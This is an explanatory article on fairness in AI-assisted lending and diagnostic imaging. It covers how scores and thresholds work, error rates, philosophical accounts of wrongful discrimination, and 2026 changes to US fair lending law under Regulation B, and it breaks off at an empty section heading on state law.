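# Fairness and Non-Discrimination in AI-Assisted Lending and Medical Diagnosis

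## How a score becomes a loan decision or a diagnosis

AI-assisted lending uses predictive models to approve and price loans, and AI-assisted diagnosis uses them to detect disease, most often in medical images. Researchers who study fairness and non-discrimination in the two fields ask what banks and hospitals owe the people they assess with these models, and when a difference in how they treat men and women, or Black and white people, wrongs someone. They also ask whether a model raises moral concerns that a loan officer or a doctor does not.

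Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, write that when US fair lending law took shape fifty years ago, borrowers typically applied in person and individual loan officers decided whom to approve and what to charge. Many people suspected that this discretion allowed bias. Over the past twenty years, software has taken over much of this work. Medical decisions also rely on rules, some of them very simple. Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, use the term "clinical algorithm" for anything from the age at which mammography starts to a system that analyses retinal scans.

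### Training, score and threshold

A developer starts with records of past cases and their outcomes, such as loans that borrowers did or did not repay and X-rays of patients who turned out to have cancer or be healthy. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match those recorded outcomes as closely as possible. Given a new person's details, the model then returns a score, which estimates how likely that person is to default on a loan or have a disease. Statisticians call the scores calibrated if they match actual rates, so that about 30 of every 100 people who score 30% default or have the disease.

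A threshold is the score at which the institution acts, for example by refusing a loan or ordering a further test. Data alone cannot determine where to set it, because the choice also requires a value judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is. A hospital that lowers its threshold catches more disease but also calls back more healthy people. A lender that refuses applicants at a lower estimated risk has fewer defaults but also turns away more people who would have repaid.

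### A personal loan, from form to interest rate

An applicant asks an online lender for $9,000 over three years. She fills in a form and consents to a credit check. Upstart (2020), a US company whose models many banks use, told the federal consumer finance regulator that the documents its applicants typically receive include this consent. Software then assembles the model's inputs from her form and her credit file. Upstart uses more than 2,500 inputs, according to StockStory's *Upstart (NASDAQ:UPST) Exceeds Q2 CY2026 Expectations, Stock Jumps 11.3%* (2026). People at the developer chose the model's inputs beforehand, along with what counts as a default and which past loans to train on. They left race and sex out of the inputs, as US lenders do to comply with fair lending law.

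Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default is 10% or higher, a cut-off that Coots and colleagues use as an illustration. If the model gives an applicant a 9% chance, the lender approves her loan, but it would have refused her if a manager had set the cut-off at 8%.

Her interest rate takes a second calculation. Coots and colleagues audited a US platform for unsecured personal loans on which no human intervenes in either approval or pricing. That lender measures risk by the cumulative loss rate, the share of the principal that it expects never to collect:

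$$\frac{1}{P_0}\sum_t f(t)\,(P_t - R_t)$$

Here P₀ is the sum lent, f(t) is the probability that the borrower defaults in period t, P_t is the principal still owed then, and R_t is what the lender expects to recover after a default. The timing matters because an early default leaves more unpaid. Suppose the applicant's 9% probability of default is made up of 4% in the first year, when $9,000 is owed, 3% in the second, when $6,000 is owed, and 2% in the third, when $3,000 is owed, and that the lender would recover nothing. The expected loss is $360 + $180 + $60 = $600, or 6.7% of the loan.

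The lender then looks up a target return on a curve, also chosen by people, that rises with the cumulative loss rate, and prices the loan to reach that target. A riskier borrower therefore pays more both to cover the larger expected loss and to reward the lender for bearing it.

If the applicant accepts the offer, she signs a promissory note. If the lender had refused her, it would have sent her an adverse action notice, the letter that tells a US applicant of a refusal. Either way, no employee may have looked at her file. The people who made the decisions that settled her case made them in advance, for every applicant.

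Those people may not work for the bank named on the contract. Partner banks have been the lenders of record for loans that Upstart's models assess, but Pape (2026) reports in *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?* that the company's own national bank is to become the primary originator. The institution that uses a model is its deployer and the firm that built it is its developer, so Upstart is about to be both.

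### A chest X-ray, from image to report

A patient with a persistent cough sees her family doctor, who sends her for a chest X-ray. *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, a consultation draft the Royal College of Radiologists circulated in 2026, sets out the next steps for a British hospital. (RIS is the department's information system, and PACS is its image archive.) The final guidance came out under the same title in October, according to Latest Health News (2026), a hospital library's bulletin.

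A radiographer takes the image and marks the examination complete, which triggers the software. A copy of the image goes from the archive to a separate platform, where one or more models analyse it for particular abnormalities. If a score is above the threshold, the software flags the image, naming the finding, such as fluid around the lung, and marking its location. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a recent product of this kind, built on a foundation model, which is a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks.

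The result goes back to the archive and to the worklist from which radiologists pick their next case. An urgent finding can move the patient up the list, so the software may affect her care before anyone reads the image. Another patient with the same disease may wait longer if the model fails to flag the image.

A radiologist then reads the X-ray alongside the patient's symptoms, earlier scans, blood tests and tissue reports. The radiologist can reject the software's flag or find something the software does not cover. The radiologist's report gives a tentative diagnosis, possible alternatives and advice on what to do next, and the radiologist is legally responsible for it whether or not AI played a part. The College worries about anchoring bias, the tendency to stick to the first answer one sees. It would like hospitals to be able to hide the software's marks from trainees until they have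 formed their own view.

People make choices at nearly every step here. Most of these choices concern this one patient, but some came earlier, such as the hospital's choice of product. That choice matters because EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Tools Show Wide Accuracy Gap in UK Study* reports striking differences in performance among seven commercial tools that researchers ran on more than 5,000 chest X-rays.

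### How widely lenders and hospitals use models in 2026

Fully automated decisions are common in online lending. Upstart states that more than 100 banks and credit unions use its models and that more than 90% of loans go through without human intervention by Upstart. The figure was 91% in the third quarter of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*. These are the company's own numbers and cover only loans made, so they don't measure how often a person reviews an application that is refused. Coots and colleagues note that traditional lenders have adopted similar models.

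In diagnosis, AI usually advises a professional. Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026) reports that by July 2026 AI was supporting one in three chest X-rays in England, across 64 of the NHS trusts that run the country's hospitals. The NHS performs over seven million chest X-rays a year, so a third is more than two million. In *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026), the Department of Health and Social Care promises the tools to every trust by 2029 and calls the technology proven.

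That word is hard to reconcile with NICE's *Information for the public*. NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and devices, found too little evidence to recommend such software for suspected lung cancer in patients referred by family doctors, and restricted it to research. It doubted how well the tools identify abnormalities and whether they shorten the time to diagnosis. The Department's early figures are relevant only to the time to diagnosis, and the comparison is imperfect because it sets an average of four days to analyse scans against eight days for "the most complex cases previously".

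A professional usually makes the decision, but there are exceptions. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, reports that Vara, a maker of breast-screening software, obtained European certification in September 2026 for reporting normal examinations without direct review by a radiologist. If the software wrongly classes an examination as normal, nobody at that step can notice the error.

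Radiology uses general language models, which produce text on any subject, mainly for written reports. The College accepts that these models can draft reports but requires radiologists to verify the result. Drafting products are on sale, and Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026) describes one that inserts the findings of imaging models into a radiologist's own templates. According to Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026), patients have also begun to ask AI models to explain their scans, and they now see nearly half of radiology reports before the doctor who ordered them does.

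### A future default and a present disease

A loan model predicts whether a borrower will default, while a diagnostic model assesses whether a patient has a disease at the time of the scan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* draws this distinction between predicting an event and detecting an existing condition, and it affects what counts as a mistake. If a biopsy finds cancer in a patient whom the software classified as healthy, the software was wrong. If an applicant with a 9% predicted risk of default does default, the prediction may still have been right, because nine in every hundred such borrowers would be expected to default. A lender can therefore test its scores only over many loans.

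The lender's own decisions make that test harder. A refused applicant never has the chance to repay, so the lender cannot directly observe how many refusals were mistaken. Upstart (2026) told its shareholders that it had expanded its training data to include a significant number of consumers who never took a loan through its platform, which may reduce this problem. The interest rate can also affect the outcome, since a higher rate means larger payments, which are harder to keep up.

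Hospitals have a milder version of the same problem. They tend to send flagged patients for a CT scan or biopsy and to follow up fewer of the rest, so a missed cancer may be found late or elsewhere. Still, the patient either has cancer or doesn't at the time of the assessment, and doctors can test for it. Other medical models predict future events, as loan scores do. For example, European doctors use SCORE2 to estimate a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years.

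### Base rates and errors

The base rate is the share of a group that has the predicted outcome, such as defaulting on a loan or having a disease. In a hypothetical example where everyone's true outcome is known, 100 of 1,000 loan applicants would default, a base rate of 10%, and 20 of 1,000 patients have the disease, a base rate of 2%.

| | Total | Refused or flagged | Approved or called healthy |
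|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 900 | 90 | 810 |
| Applicants who would default | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Patients without the disease | 980 | 98 | 882 |
| Patients with the disease | 20 | 18 | 2 |

The wrongful refusal rate is the share refused among applicants who would have repaid, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Its medical counterpart is the false alarm rate, the share flagged among patients without the disease, here 98 of 980, or 10%. The missed-case rate is the share classified as healthy among patients with the disease, here 2 of 20, or 10%. The corresponding error in lending is approving someone who will default. The lender approves 40 of the 100 applicants who will default, which costs it money and can leave the borrowers with debt and damaged credit records.

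Each rate is a share of the people with the same true outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead defines the false positive rate, the usual technical name for the false alarm rate, as a share of everyone the system flags. For these patients that would be 98 of 116, or 84%. The 10% is the chance that a healthy patient gets a false alarm, while the 84% is the chance that a flagged patient is healthy. The 84% is so high because the disease is rare, and it would fall with a higher base rate even if the model made errors at the same rates. Differences in base rates between groups are also why an institution usually cannot equalise every measure of fairness at once.

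### Direct and indirect discrimination

A protected characteristic is a trait such as race, sex or age on which law or morality restricts unequal treatment. In US lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers characteristics including race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance, according to the Upstart annual report reproduced in Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*. Doctors have more reason than lenders to consider some of these traits, since a patient's age and sex often affect which diseases are likely.

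Direct discrimination, known in US law as disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. A lender does this if it adds a percentage point to the interest rate for women, and a clinic does it if it reads Black patients' scans last because of their race.

Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact in US law, occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. A lender that makes no loans below $10,000 may exclude more Black than white applicants, and would then have to show that the minimum serves a legitimate purpose. Chakradeo and colleagues cite US research on breast cancer which found that screening should begin ten years earlier for Black patients than for white patients to achieve similar detection rates. A starting age of 40 for everyone therefore serves Black women worse. Whether it amounts to discrimination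 depends on whether a health service can adequately justify it.

A model can still reflect a protected characteristic that was left out of it, because other inputs may be correlated with that characteristic and act as proxies for it. The platform that Coots and colleagues audited had no record of its applicants' race or sex, so for the audit it estimated race from surname and address, and sex from first name. Any model that uses an address could reflect part of the same correlation, even if no one intended it. In an American hospital, the type of insurance on a patient's record can also be a proxy for race.

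## What fairness lenders owe applicants and clinicians owe patients

The definitions of direct and indirect discrimination describe how a disadvantage comes about, but not why it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* begins with a morally neutral definition, in which discriminating against someone means disadvantaging her because of a trait she has. Philosophers have mostly explained what makes discrimination wrong for human discriminators, such as an employer who fires a woman because he dislikes women. But a model has no likes or dislikes, and the people who built it may have meant no harm.

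Two hypothetical cases help test the theories. In both, nobody at the institution bears anyone ill will. In the first, a lender trains a model on accurate records and leaves race out, but the model rejects a larger share of Black applicants than of white ones, mainly because job discrimination has left them with lower incomes. In the second, a hospital uses an X-ray model that misses more cancers in women because few of the training images came from women.

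### Four accounts of wrongful discrimination

The simplest account of why discrimination is wrong holds that causing harm counts morally against an act and that discrimination often causes harm. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen adds a special concern for people who are already badly off and do not deserve to be. Attitudes play no part in this account, since a missed cancer, for example, harms the patient whatever anyone intended. The account therefore applies to a model as readily as to a loan officer.

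Critics reply that some discrimination is wrong but harmless. Suppose an employer fires a woman out of sexism and hides his motive, and she soon finds a better-paid job. He still seems to have wronged her. Lippert-Rasmussen can answer that the employer showed bad character but did nothing impermissible. The dispute matters less for a model because it has no hidden motive to condemn.

Deciding when a difference between groups counts as harm is harder with models. Thomsen, in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, imagines a cancer test that is right for 99% of majority patients and 95% of minority patients. If the developer could improve it for the minority without making it worse for the majority, the existing test harms minority patients. If nobody could improve it, Thomsen concludes that the difference does not harm them in this way, because no alternative would have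 spared them the errors. The alternatives include doctors working without the model. The difficult case is when any improvement for the minority would make the test less accurate for the majority. Thomsen then considers how vulnerable the members of each group are. Whether the hospital's X-ray model harms women therefore depends partly on whether anyone could have collected more images of women.

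Benjamin Eidelson, a legal philosopher at Harvard, argues that the wrong of discrimination lies in the discriminator's reasoning. In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), he starts from the premise that people are moral equals and argues that respecting an equal means giving her interests the same weight as anyone else's. A sexist employer discounts a woman's interests for no good reason, so he disrespects her even if she ends up better off. This account depends on the contested claim that a person's reasons can make an otherwise permissible act wrong. The moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that reasons usually affect only how much praise or blame a person deserves, although he makes an exception for discrimination.

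A model does not deliberate, so in Eidelson's sense it cannot disrespect anyone, but the people who choose and build it can. A manager who buys the X-ray model without asking how well it works for women gives their interests too little weight, even while wishing them well. The philosopher Sophia Moreau similarly treats indirect discrimination as a form of negligence. But if the lender examined its model carefully, gave its Black applicants' interests their full weight, and found no workable alternative, it is hard to find any disrespect. Eidelson accepts this kind of result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that indirect discrimination is not really discrimination in the moral sense, although governments have good reason to restrict it because this opens opportunities to disadvantaged groups.

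Deborah Hellman, an American law professor, argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people by treating them as worth less than others. What counts as demeaning depends on history and social convention. Her example comes from Nelson Mandela's autobiography. Under apartheid, South African prisons gave white and Asian prisoners long trousers but made Black prisoners wear shorts, which suited the climate but marked Black men as boys.

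On Hellman's account, an act can demean people who never feel demeaned, even if no one intends it. Reinhardt argues in *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?* that this makes the account suit algorithms, which have no intentions and whose unequal effects people often fail to notice. Hellman also requires the discriminator to have power over the person. Reinhardt objects that equals can demean each other too, but banks and hospitals normally have that power over applicants and patients anyway.

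A rule that charges women more has an obvious meaning, but a model's refusal based on thousands of inputs may have none that an applicant could recognise. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, accepts that indirect discrimination is far less likely to demean than explicit classification by race or sex. Sahlgren (2020), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Discrimination and Disrespect*, combines Eidelson's theory with an appeal to harm, demeaning messages and stigma, and concludes that in some limited cases algorithmic discrimination may be morally neutral if the institution keeps it secret, though many people would think that secrecy makes it worse.

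Moreau's own theory has more than one part. She argues that discrimination is wrong when it fails to treat people as equals, which can happen in three ways:

- It can keep a social group in a subordinate position, with less power and consideration than others.
- It can deny people deliberative freedom, the freedom to make choices about their lives without always having to count a trait such as their race as a cost.
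- It can deny them a basic good, one that they need in order to be, and be seen as, full participants in society.

Any one of these wrongs is enough, and none requires hostility. The X-ray model treats men's bodies as the norm, which Moreau thinks is one way institutions keep a group subordinate. A lender that refuses people credit may keep them from buying a home. Critics suspect that the second and third wrongs are forms of subordination, since a good counts as basic only if equal standing depends on it. That would leave open why subordination is wrong, and the obvious answers are that it harms people or disrespects them. Even so, neither subordination nor harm depends on anyone's attitude, so a lender cannot defend its model merely by showing that nobody who built it was prejudiced.

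### What a lender may do and a clinician may not

A lender may pursue its own profit, and it wrongs no one merely by refusing a loan on which it expects to lose money. But a clinician has accepted a duty to act for the patient. A radiologist who noticed a tumour and left it out of the report because treating it would be unprofitable would betray the patient.

Applicants and patients also want different things from a score. Thomsen contrasts diagnosis with parole. A patient wants the right answer, because a false alarm can lead to harmful treatment and a missed tumour can kill. A prisoner seeking release wants a low risk score whether or not it is correct. Loan applicants are more like the prisoner, since most want approval even if the lender has underestimated their risk. Making a model more accurate usually benefits a hospital's patients, but in lending it benefits the lender first, and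 the lender will reject some applicants it would previously have approved.

The contrast weakens when hospitals have to ration time. In another of Thomsen's examples, a university has 100 places, so ranking one applicant higher pushes another down. A radiologist's worklist is much the same, because moving one patient up delays another. The hospital then has to be fair between patients as well as loyal to each of them.

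Acting in a patient's interest can require doctors to treat patients differently. Reinhardt gives the example of aspirin, which is suitable for a healthy adult with a headache but can trigger Reye's syndrome, a potentially fatal illness, in a one-year-old. Lenders seldom treat borrowers differently for the borrowers' own benefit. When they consider a borrower's age or sex, they usually do so to protect their own money.

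### When past injustice raises a person's risk

In the first test case, the lender's Black applicants are more likely to default on average, partly because of an injustice that the lender did not commit. Hellman thinks the lender should still take that injustice into account. By her definition, an institution compounds an injustice if it takes the injustice or its immediate effects as a reason for acting, and thereby makes the harm worse or more lasting.

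*Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson, 2021) recounts Hellman's example of an entrepreneur who opens a business near a struggling competitor. If the competitor is struggling because of a robbery, the new business adds to the harm. But the entrepreneur compounds the injustice only if the robbery, or the weakness it caused, was a reason for opening.

In Hellman's lending example, employers are less likely to interview a man called Darnell because of his Black-sounding name, so he earns less than he otherwise would. The lender knows that judging people by income disadvantages Black applicants, so it uses machine learning to find other predictors and replaces income with credit history, health and marital status. Yet low pay may have damaged Darnell's credit history, discrimination may have damaged his health, and men with low salaries are less likely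 to marry. The lender therefore still refuses him because of the effects of discrimination. Better data would not solve the problem, because the lender's data about Darnell is already accurate.

Hellman claims only that compounding an injustice counts as a reason against a decision. The lender also has good reasons to avoid loans that people are unlikely to repay, and she allows that her principle may help only applicants who narrowly miss approval. If the lender refuses everyone with at least a 10% chance of default, the principle might be enough to justify a loan to someone at 10.5%, but hardly to someone at 30%.

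Competition and uncertainty also create practical difficulties. Hellman discusses a life insurer that charges victims of domestic abuse ordinary premiums, even though they are more likely to die, and spreads the cost over all its customers. Some of those customers may leave for a cheaper rival, so the practice may require a law that binds every insurer. A lender also cannot be certain that injustice explains a particular applicant's low income. Hellman answers that institutions must act on the best evidence they have, and that their reason to take injustice into account is weaker when the link to injustice is less likely.

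Eidelson agrees that even accurate predictions can be morally troubling, but he doubts that they involve the personal wrong Hellman describes. He objects instead to patterned inequality, meaning inequality that follows lines such as race or sex. It sustains stereotypes. For example, people who expect employers to reject them see less point in acquiring skills, and employers then take the lack of skills as confirming the stereotype. It also concentrates disadvantage in particular families and neighbourhoods, where one person's setback affects many others. A model that predicts well will tend to preserve the pattern. Eidelson thinks these harms would be just as bad if the pattern had arisen innocently.

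Hellman's and Eidelson's views differ on a 1977 case in which the US Supreme Court recognised a claim of indirect sex discrimination against a minimum height for prison guards. The rule excluded far more women than men, but women are not shorter because of an injustice, so Hellman cannot object that the rule compounded one. She acknowledges that her principle does not cover every case of indirect discrimination. Eidelson can object that the rule worsened the pattern of inequality. But Hellman can explain why Darnell himself has a complaint, while for Eidelson he matters mainly because approving him would improve the pattern.

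Eidelson also notes that the people in Hellman's examples are already badly off through no fault of their own, which by itself is a reason not to make their lives worse. Suppose two applicants have the same low income, one because of discrimination and the other because of an illness. If the lender has just as much reason to help the second, the history of injustice gives it no additional reason to help the first. Hellman is open to the idea that institutions should also avoid compounding misfortune, but the more weight she gives it, the less injustice in particular explains.

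Eidelson's view does not always require lenders to approve more people from disadvantaged groups. He imagines a bank that relaxes its mortgage criteria and so lends to more Black applicants, many of whom default and lose their homes. If this left them worse off than a refusal would have, and deepened the inequality, his argument would favour the stricter criteria.

In medicine, the same information about risk can help the patient. Hellman cites research suggesting that the stress of discrimination damages health. If that stress has raised Black patients' risk of a disease, a doctor who tests them earlier because of it is responding to an effect of injustice, but does not compound the injustice because the testing reduces the harm. A hospital could compound the injustice by reserving a scarce treatment for healthier patients because they are likely to benefit more.

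### Worse than others, or worse than one was due

The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished what a person is due in comparison with others from what she is due regardless of how others are treated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on algorithmic fairness sorts complaints the same way. An applicant makes a comparative complaint if she points to a man with the same finances whose loan the lender approved. A patient makes a non-comparative complaint if she says that a competent reading of her X-ray would have found the tumour. Her complaint would stand even if the hospital had missed every other patient's tumour.

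A lender's duties are largely comparative. It owes nobody a loan, but it must judge applicants by standards it can defend to all of them. A clinician owes each patient competent care, and equality between patients is a poor substitute for that. In Thomsen's example, a test is 99% accurate for majority patients and 95% accurate for minority patients. The hospital could remove the difference by making the test worse for the majority, but this would cause misdiagnoses and benefit nobody. Some egalitarians hold that such levelling down is better in one respect, because the outcome is more equal. Thomsen replies that egalitarians care about how well people's whole lives go, which equal accuracy often doesn't reflect. This is a reason for caution about any statistical criterion of fairness. The minority patients have a stronger complaint if someone could have made the test better for them and did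 not.

One non-comparative complaint, that a person is being judged by her group, seems to apply to every predictive model. In *Differences That Make a Difference*, Hinsch imagines an ambitious young woman who says "Don't judge me by my group!" because her prospective employer expects women to give up their careers for family reasons. A loan applicant could say the same. If the model gives her a 9% chance of default, that figure is based on what happened to other borrowers with similar records, and she may be quite sure that she will repay.

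The usual reply is that human judgment generalises too, an argument the legal scholar Frederick Schauer developed in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). A loan officer who distrusts an applicant with two missed payments relies on experience of other borrowers who missed payments. A doctor who suspects pneumonia from a cough and a fever relies on what happened to earlier patients. People who ask for individual treatment often want the decision-maker to consider more facts about them, but those facts are also informative only because of what is known about others. Schauer also argues that fairness sometimes requires ignoring real differences. Airports, for instance, screen everyone's bags although some passengers pose a greater risk.

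Narrower versions of the complaint still hold. An applicant can reasonably object if the lender relied on her neighbourhood when it could have looked at her own payments. A model with thousands of inputs may give her less reason to object than a loan officer with a short checklist would. Eidelson asks for more. He permits generalisations about groups, but thinks the decision-maker should also pay attention to how a person's own choices distinguish her from the group.

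Poor people who would repay a loan may lack the features that predict repayment, so they cannot show that they differ from people who would default. The philosopher David Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness". Patients are usually better placed because a biopsy can show whether the model was right about them, whereas an applicant who is refused a loan cannot prove the model wrong by repaying.

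### Three ways a concern could be distinct

If people also generalise, generalising cannot be what sets models apart. A concern about models could be distinct in three ways. It might be a new kind of wrong that no human decision-maker could commit. It might be a familiar wrong with a new cause, as when a hospital neglects women because its software learned mostly from images of men. Or models might change the scale of a familiar wrong, its visibility, or how easily people can hold someone accountable for it.

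Hellman and Hinsch both emphasise scale. Hellman holds that data-driven decisions differ from older ones in degree, because institutions can now base more kinds of decision on more data and may therefore compound more injustice. Hinsch argues that the ethical problems of profiling have little to do with computers themselves, but that greater scale and predictive power increase the impact of existing prejudices. A single model can score applicants at a hundred banks, whereas a prejudiced loan officer affects only the people who apply to that officer. If every lender uses the same model, an applicant it wrongly scores as a bad risk may be unable to borrow at all. Kathleen Creel and Hellman consider this kind of exclusion a moral concern in its own right.

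Models can make discrimination easier or harder to see. An applicant knows only her own result, but an auditor with the lender's records can look for patterns across all applicants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on algorithmic fairness cites a comparison of algorithms to a mirror. If a model that has no information about race still recommends far fewer loans to Black applicants, the effects of past injustice become hard to overlook. Hinsch adds that explicit programming is, at least in principle, easier to monitor than human intuition.

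However, people may be slower to demand an answer when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination* predicts this on the ground that people think machines lack the motivation to be prejudiced. There may also be harms for which nobody meets the usual conditions for blame.

The encyclopedia's entry concludes that algorithmic fairness is ordinary fairness, itself a contested notion, applied to decisions that use algorithms, rather than a separate moral notion. Ordinary fairness might still include a requirement that only machines fail to meet, and the entry reports an argument of this type by the philosopher Linda Eggert.

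Eggert points out that moral duties do not constrain machines as they constrain people. Machines also lack what she calls moral receptiveness, the ability to appreciate the moral dimension of their actions. The argument that an automated decision wrongs someone also needs the premise that people are entitled, at least for some decisions, to a decision-maker with this ability. If they are, an automated refusal could wrong an applicant even if her score was accurate and a loan officer would also have refused her.

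Suppose a loan applicant missed several payments while nursing her dying mother. Adding family illness to the model's inputs might improve its prediction, but the model still could not appreciate why her reason for missing the payments matters morally. A loan officer could, and might make an exception for her.

Moral receptiveness does not guarantee fair treatment, though. The economist Alex Albright found that judges who were free to depart from bail recommendations based on risk scores were more likely to impose cash bail against the recommendation when the defendant was Black than when the defendant was white. Also, the people who chose the lender's cut-off could appreciate what it would do to applicants, even though they never considered this applicant. Whether that is enough depends on whether the lender owes her attention to her own case or only a rule made with proper care.

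It is also unclear whether adding a person at the end would satisfy Eggert. A fair procedure may have to treat the person it affects as free. When someone uses an algorithm and then justifies the result to that person, whether they meet this condition depends on the circumstances, according to an essay from the Prindle Institute (2026). An employee who only reads out the score contributes no moral judgment.

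The argument is less persuasive for reading an X-ray. Whether a shadow is a tumour is a question of fact, and the patient mainly wants the correct answer. She has more reason to want a human being when she hears the diagnosis and has to choose a treatment.

Eggert's argument may also apply to methods much older than AI. A clerk might add up an applicant's points on a paper scorecard and have no authority to depart from the total. The clerk can understand what a refusal will mean to the applicant but can do nothing about it. If the applicant has the same complaint against the scorecard as against the model, the wrong lies in deciding by a fixed formula.

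## What the law requires of lenders and hospitals

Philosophers disagree about whether an institution can wrongfully discriminate without anyone there intending harm. For almost fifty years, federal credit regulators in the United States held that it could. The federal regulator abandoned that position in 2026, although several states still hold it. American hospitals and European institutions are subject to separate rules, which depend less on motives or outcomes than on how carefully an institution chooses and supervises its models.

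### Two lending statutes and a three-step test

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and added race, age and other characteristics two years later. The Act covers every aspect of a credit transaction, including the interest rate and the approval decision. Its detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve wrote and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over in 2011.

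The Fair Housing Act of 1968 applies to housing, including mortgages and other loans secured by a home. Unlike the credit statute, it explicitly protects disabled people and families with children, but it does not cover age or marital status. An unsecured personal loan normally falls under the credit statute alone.

Both statutes forbid direct discrimination. American lawyers assess indirect discrimination with a test that grew out of employment cases, beginning with the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) formally adopted a three-part version for housing in 2013 (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026).

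Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants. The adverse impact ratio, which is the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's, is 42/60, or 0.70. The test then runs as follows:

1. The person complaining must show that a particular practice, here the use of the model, causes the disparity.
2. The lender must show that the practice serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default.
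3. The person complaining can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet that need about as well. An example would be a second model that predicts default equally accurately and approves 50% of Black applicants.

The lender's intentions are irrelevant at every step. The test also does not require equal approval rates. If nobody can find a workable alternative, the lender may keep using its model despite the disparity.

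### Regulation B without the effects test

On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a rule, effective July 21, that removed this test, which Regulation B called the "effects test". Under the new wording, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it functions as a proxy that someone designed or applied in order to advantage or disadvantage people with a protected characteristic. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026), a claim will need evidence of intentional bias, such as emails.

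The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricted special purpose credit programmes, which lenders use to help groups that have trouble borrowing. Commercial lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programmes.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) gives the bureau's reasons, chiefly the wording of the statute. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that an anti-discrimination law covers indirect discrimination if its text refers to the consequences of actions, not only to the actors' mindset, and if this reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act refers to a consequence when it makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The bureau finds no such reference in the credit statute, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race.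 The old regulation had relied instead on congressional committee reports, including a 1976 Senate report which said that courts could consider the effects of a creditor's practices.

The bureau also worries that the threat of liability might lead lenders to adjust their policies to even out approvals between racial groups, and so treat applicants differently because of race. It thinks this could conflict with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It adds that the burden on developers and users of AI could impede models that would extend credit to more people. Opponents objected that the bureau had given no examples of lenders taking race into account to avoid liability.

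The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, sets out the critics' case in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. It argues that *Griggs* used the language of the credit statute and that Congress modelled the statute on that decision. Regulators and courts had read the law this way for fifty years, under administrations of both parties, and Congress had amended it several times without objecting.

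Critics have a stronger textual argument in the Fair Housing Act's provision on home loans. Like the credit statute, that provision does not mention consequences, yet the Supreme Court held that it covers indirect discrimination. The CFPB replies that the same section exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race. The exemption would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination, and the bureau finds no comparable evidence in the credit statute. Critics point to the credit statute's provision on punitive damages, under which courts consider how far a violation was intentional. This seems to imply that some violations are unintentional, but the bureau thinks it may refer to degrees of intent.

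The bureau's reading does not bind the courts, because the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* (2024) that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. The bureau counts two federal appeals courts that have found that the credit statute covers indirect discrimination and two more that have assumed it does, although the bureau considers their analysis thin. An applicant can therefore still bring such a claim, but must now persuade a judge that the regulation is wrong.

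Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Many commenters warned that intent is especially hard to prove when a model makes the decision. The bureau answered that lenders remain liable if they use neutral criteria as proxies or pretexts for discrimination. That would cover a lender that deliberately used postcodes to exclude Black applicants, but not one whose model rejects more Black applicants without anyone at the lender intending it. The bureau attributes this result to Congress.

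Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance brought the first in the federal court in Washington. According to NCLC, the plaintiffs allege that the rule contradicts the statute, that the bureau analysed the costs inadequately and allowed too little time for comment, and that the acting director lacked authority. They did not ask for temporary relief, so the rule took effect while the case was pending.

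The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second lawsuit on October 29, 2026, in the federal court in Massachusetts. According to NCLC's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), the suit challenges all three changes. Neither case had a reported ruling by early December, and the rule remains in force.

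Mortgage applicants are in a better position because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision interpreted the Fair Housing Act itself. In January 2026, HUD proposed to repeal its regulations on indirect discrimination and leave the standards to the courts (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations*, 2026). Repeal would remove HUD's version of the test but leave the Court's decision in place. A Black applicant may therefore have a federal claim against a lender's mortgage model and a much weaker one against its personal loan model, even if both produce the same disparity for the same reasons.

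### State law and the Earnest settlement

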